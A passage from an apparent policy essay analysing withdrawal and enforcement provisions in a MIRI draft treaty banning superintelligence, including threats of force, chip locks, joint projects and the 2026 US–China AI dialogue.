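The MIRI draft also lets a state withdraw to protect its supreme interests, but requires 12 months' notice. During that year, the state must help the technical body confirm that it will be unable to build dangerous AI after it leaves. It must hand over its large chip clusters and chipmaking equipment or permanently disable them.

Leaving the treaty does not end the other parties' right to take "protective actions". If they have credible evidence that any state, member or not, is working towards superintelligence, they may sabotage its project by hacking, seize its chips or attack its data centres. A state therefore can't gain permission to build superintelligence by withdrawing and declaring that the conditions for lifting the ban have been met.

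This goes much further than the NPT, which let North Korea keep its reactor and spent fuel. The Security Council moved partway in this direction in 2009. It affirmed that a state remains responsible for violations it committed before leaving the NPT, and it encouraged exporters to require the return of nuclear equipment and materials if a buyer withdraws.

The weak point is the year of notice, because a state with hidden chips could finish a prohibited training run before its withdrawal took effect. The draft requires monitoring of any cluster with more computing power than 16 H100 chips. Running at half speed, 16 H100s would take about four years to perform 10²⁴ operations, the treaty's limit for a training run. At the same speed, 10,000 hidden H100s could reach the limit in under two and a half days and perform a hundred times as many operations in under eight months.

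Scher and colleagues acknowledge that letting countries keep their chips may leave too little time to stop a state that breaks the rules. If countries scrapped existing chips and the factories that make them, rebuilding might take a decade or more. They do not require this because it would also end safe uses of AI, and they are optimistic that strong verification and the political will to enforce the rules would be enough.

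### If the United States or China leaves

If the United States gave notice of withdrawal, it would keep its seat on the Executive Council during its final year as a member. The council needs consensus to order a challenge inspection, a short-notice visit to a suspicious site, so the United States could block inspections of its own data centres that year. It could also veto the technical body's decisions about which chips to remove. China would still receive the technical body's existing data and could use its own intelligence agencies, but it might not be able to get inspectors into American data centres.

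Once the United States left, China would be the only Council member unless the two had already admitted others. Any order against an American project would look like a demand from China.

*A Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, the version that accompanies Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, avoids this problem. Its council has 15 seats, five of them for the permanent members of the UN Security Council, and approves inspections by majority vote, so no state could block one alone. But the majority could overrule the United States or China on other matters, which would make them less willing to join and more likely to leave.

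Under either version, the government would have to give up the chips it needed for its project. A country that left because it wanted to build general autonomous AI would be very unlikely to do this voluntarily. The other parties could then try sanctions, which might work against a small country that buys its chips abroad but would be much weaker against the United States or China. If those failed, the other parties would have few options except force.

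### Objections to the threat of force

A threat to bomb data centres in a country with nuclear weapons is hard to believe. No state attacked North Korea when it left the NPT, though it had not yet tested a weapon. Scher and colleagues answer that governments would be willing to enforce the treaty if they understood the risk of extinction. But a government that has just declared the exit criteria met doesn't think its project will cause extinction. It might read the threat as an attempt to protect a rival's position and go ahead, expecting no attack.

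If the others did attack, they could start the kind of catastrophe the treaty is supposed to prevent. Scher and colleagues argue that a single superintelligence outside the treaty would be as dangerous as a mass nuclear exchange. They propose starting with diplomacy and sanctions. If they are right about the danger, threatening force is reasonable. But other governments would have to be very confident of the danger before risking a nuclear war, and they would probably be judging it from incomplete intelligence.

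A state could also use the treaty as a pretext to attack an enemy. The draft requires protective actions to be necessary and proportionate, and forbids using them to take territory or change a regime. It also calls on the attacker to explain publicly what would end the attack. These limits would help other governments condemn a false claim, but they would not stop the attack. The United States invaded Iraq in 2003 over weapons that Iraq no longer had, without the UN Security Council's authorisation.

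Letting each party judge the evidence also reintroduces the unilateralist's curse. If ten states each have a 5% chance of wrongly concluding that a neighbour is building superintelligence, there is again a 40% chance that at least one has a mistaken reason to attack. Requiring a second state to confirm the evidence would reduce this risk. The treaty could allow an exception when a dangerous training run was about to finish, but an attacker would then have a reason to claim that every case was urgent.

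### Safeguards short of force

A treaty could require experts from other countries to review the system jointly before a national certifier's finding is recognised. As the table shows, even one or two independent approvals can greatly reduce the chance of a mistake. But the reviewers would need to run their own tests, and a state may hesitate to show its best system to a rival's scientists. Joint review also would not stop a government that has decided to leave the treaty anyway.

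Shared locks on chips could stop such a government directly. Each chip could refuse to take part in a large training run unless it regularly received codes from both the United States and China. Either country could then stop the other's run without attacking anything. The locks should leave existing AI running, or each side would fear that the other could shut down its hospitals. But the technology isn't ready. Scher and colleagues want the parties to develop tamper-resistant controls but would rely on inspectors with physical access at first. They think owners could probably defeat remote checks if nobody knew where the chips were. China also makes its own chips, and a country that controls a factory could produce some without locks.

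The parties could also agree to lift the ban on the same day, so that none gets a head start. A country with more chips could still train a larger system in the first month, which would give a country with fewer chips a reason to keep postponing the date. Limiting every country's first projects to the same amount of compute would make the arrangement more acceptable.

A jointly run first project would go further. Scher and colleagues include a globally monitored project among their possible conditions for lifting the restrictions. The International Space Station is an encouraging precedent. The American side supplies most of its electricity and the Russian side much of the propulsion that keeps it in orbit, and the two countries kept operating it together after Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022. But a partner in an AI project could copy the model's weights and leave, which neither country can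 do with the station. The project would have to store the weights so that neither government could remove them alone. It would also give two governments control of a very powerful system, and other countries might object to that as strongly as to a private monopoly.

Joint review and a joint project look like the best combination if the United States and China trust each other enough to allow them, but without that trust, chip locks would be more useful.

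### The US–China dialogue since September 2026

The two governments are still at a much earlier stage. They held their first AI dialogue during trade talks in September, according to *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026) in the Chinese state newspaper Global Times. After Xi Jinping's visit to Washington later that month, both sides promised to continue the dialogue in the autumn and to set up a channel for communicating about AI incidents. The two official texts, quoted in ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026), make nearly the same commitments, although the White House calls the technology "super intelligence". InfoCom reported that the White House had not said when the channel would open, which incidents it would cover or what information the countries would share.

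In a November speech, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the US and China were still establishing the channel. He also expected them to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release, according to the Russian state outlet Sputnik's *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026). This exchange could matter for a future ban because a joint review would need tests that both countries trusted.

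Presidents Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Bessent said afterwards that they had agreed no major military operation should begin without human involvement. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* reports that no written statement from the talks included this agreement. In its account, China called for keeping AI under human control but mentioned no specific limits on military systems, according to the Czech site Centrum.cz's *O životě a smrti nesmí rozhodovat algoritmus*. TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* points out that neither government has explained how anyone would monitor compliance.

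Trump also announced that the two countries would adopt some "joint guardrails", according to Frudd's *Bessent* (2026), but Bessent insisted that the United States "must stay ahead". Three days before the Shenzhen meeting, the Commerce Department had further restricted China's access to advanced chips, including those it rents in other countries, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*.

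Even a working incident channel requires decisions neither government has announced. Paul Triolo, a technology policy consultant quoted in VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*, says each country would first have to make its own companies report serious incidents. The two would then have to agree on which incidents were serious enough to report to each other. Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official, thinks the modest results of the September summit may be close to the most current relations allow. Trump and Xi expect to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami in December, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*.
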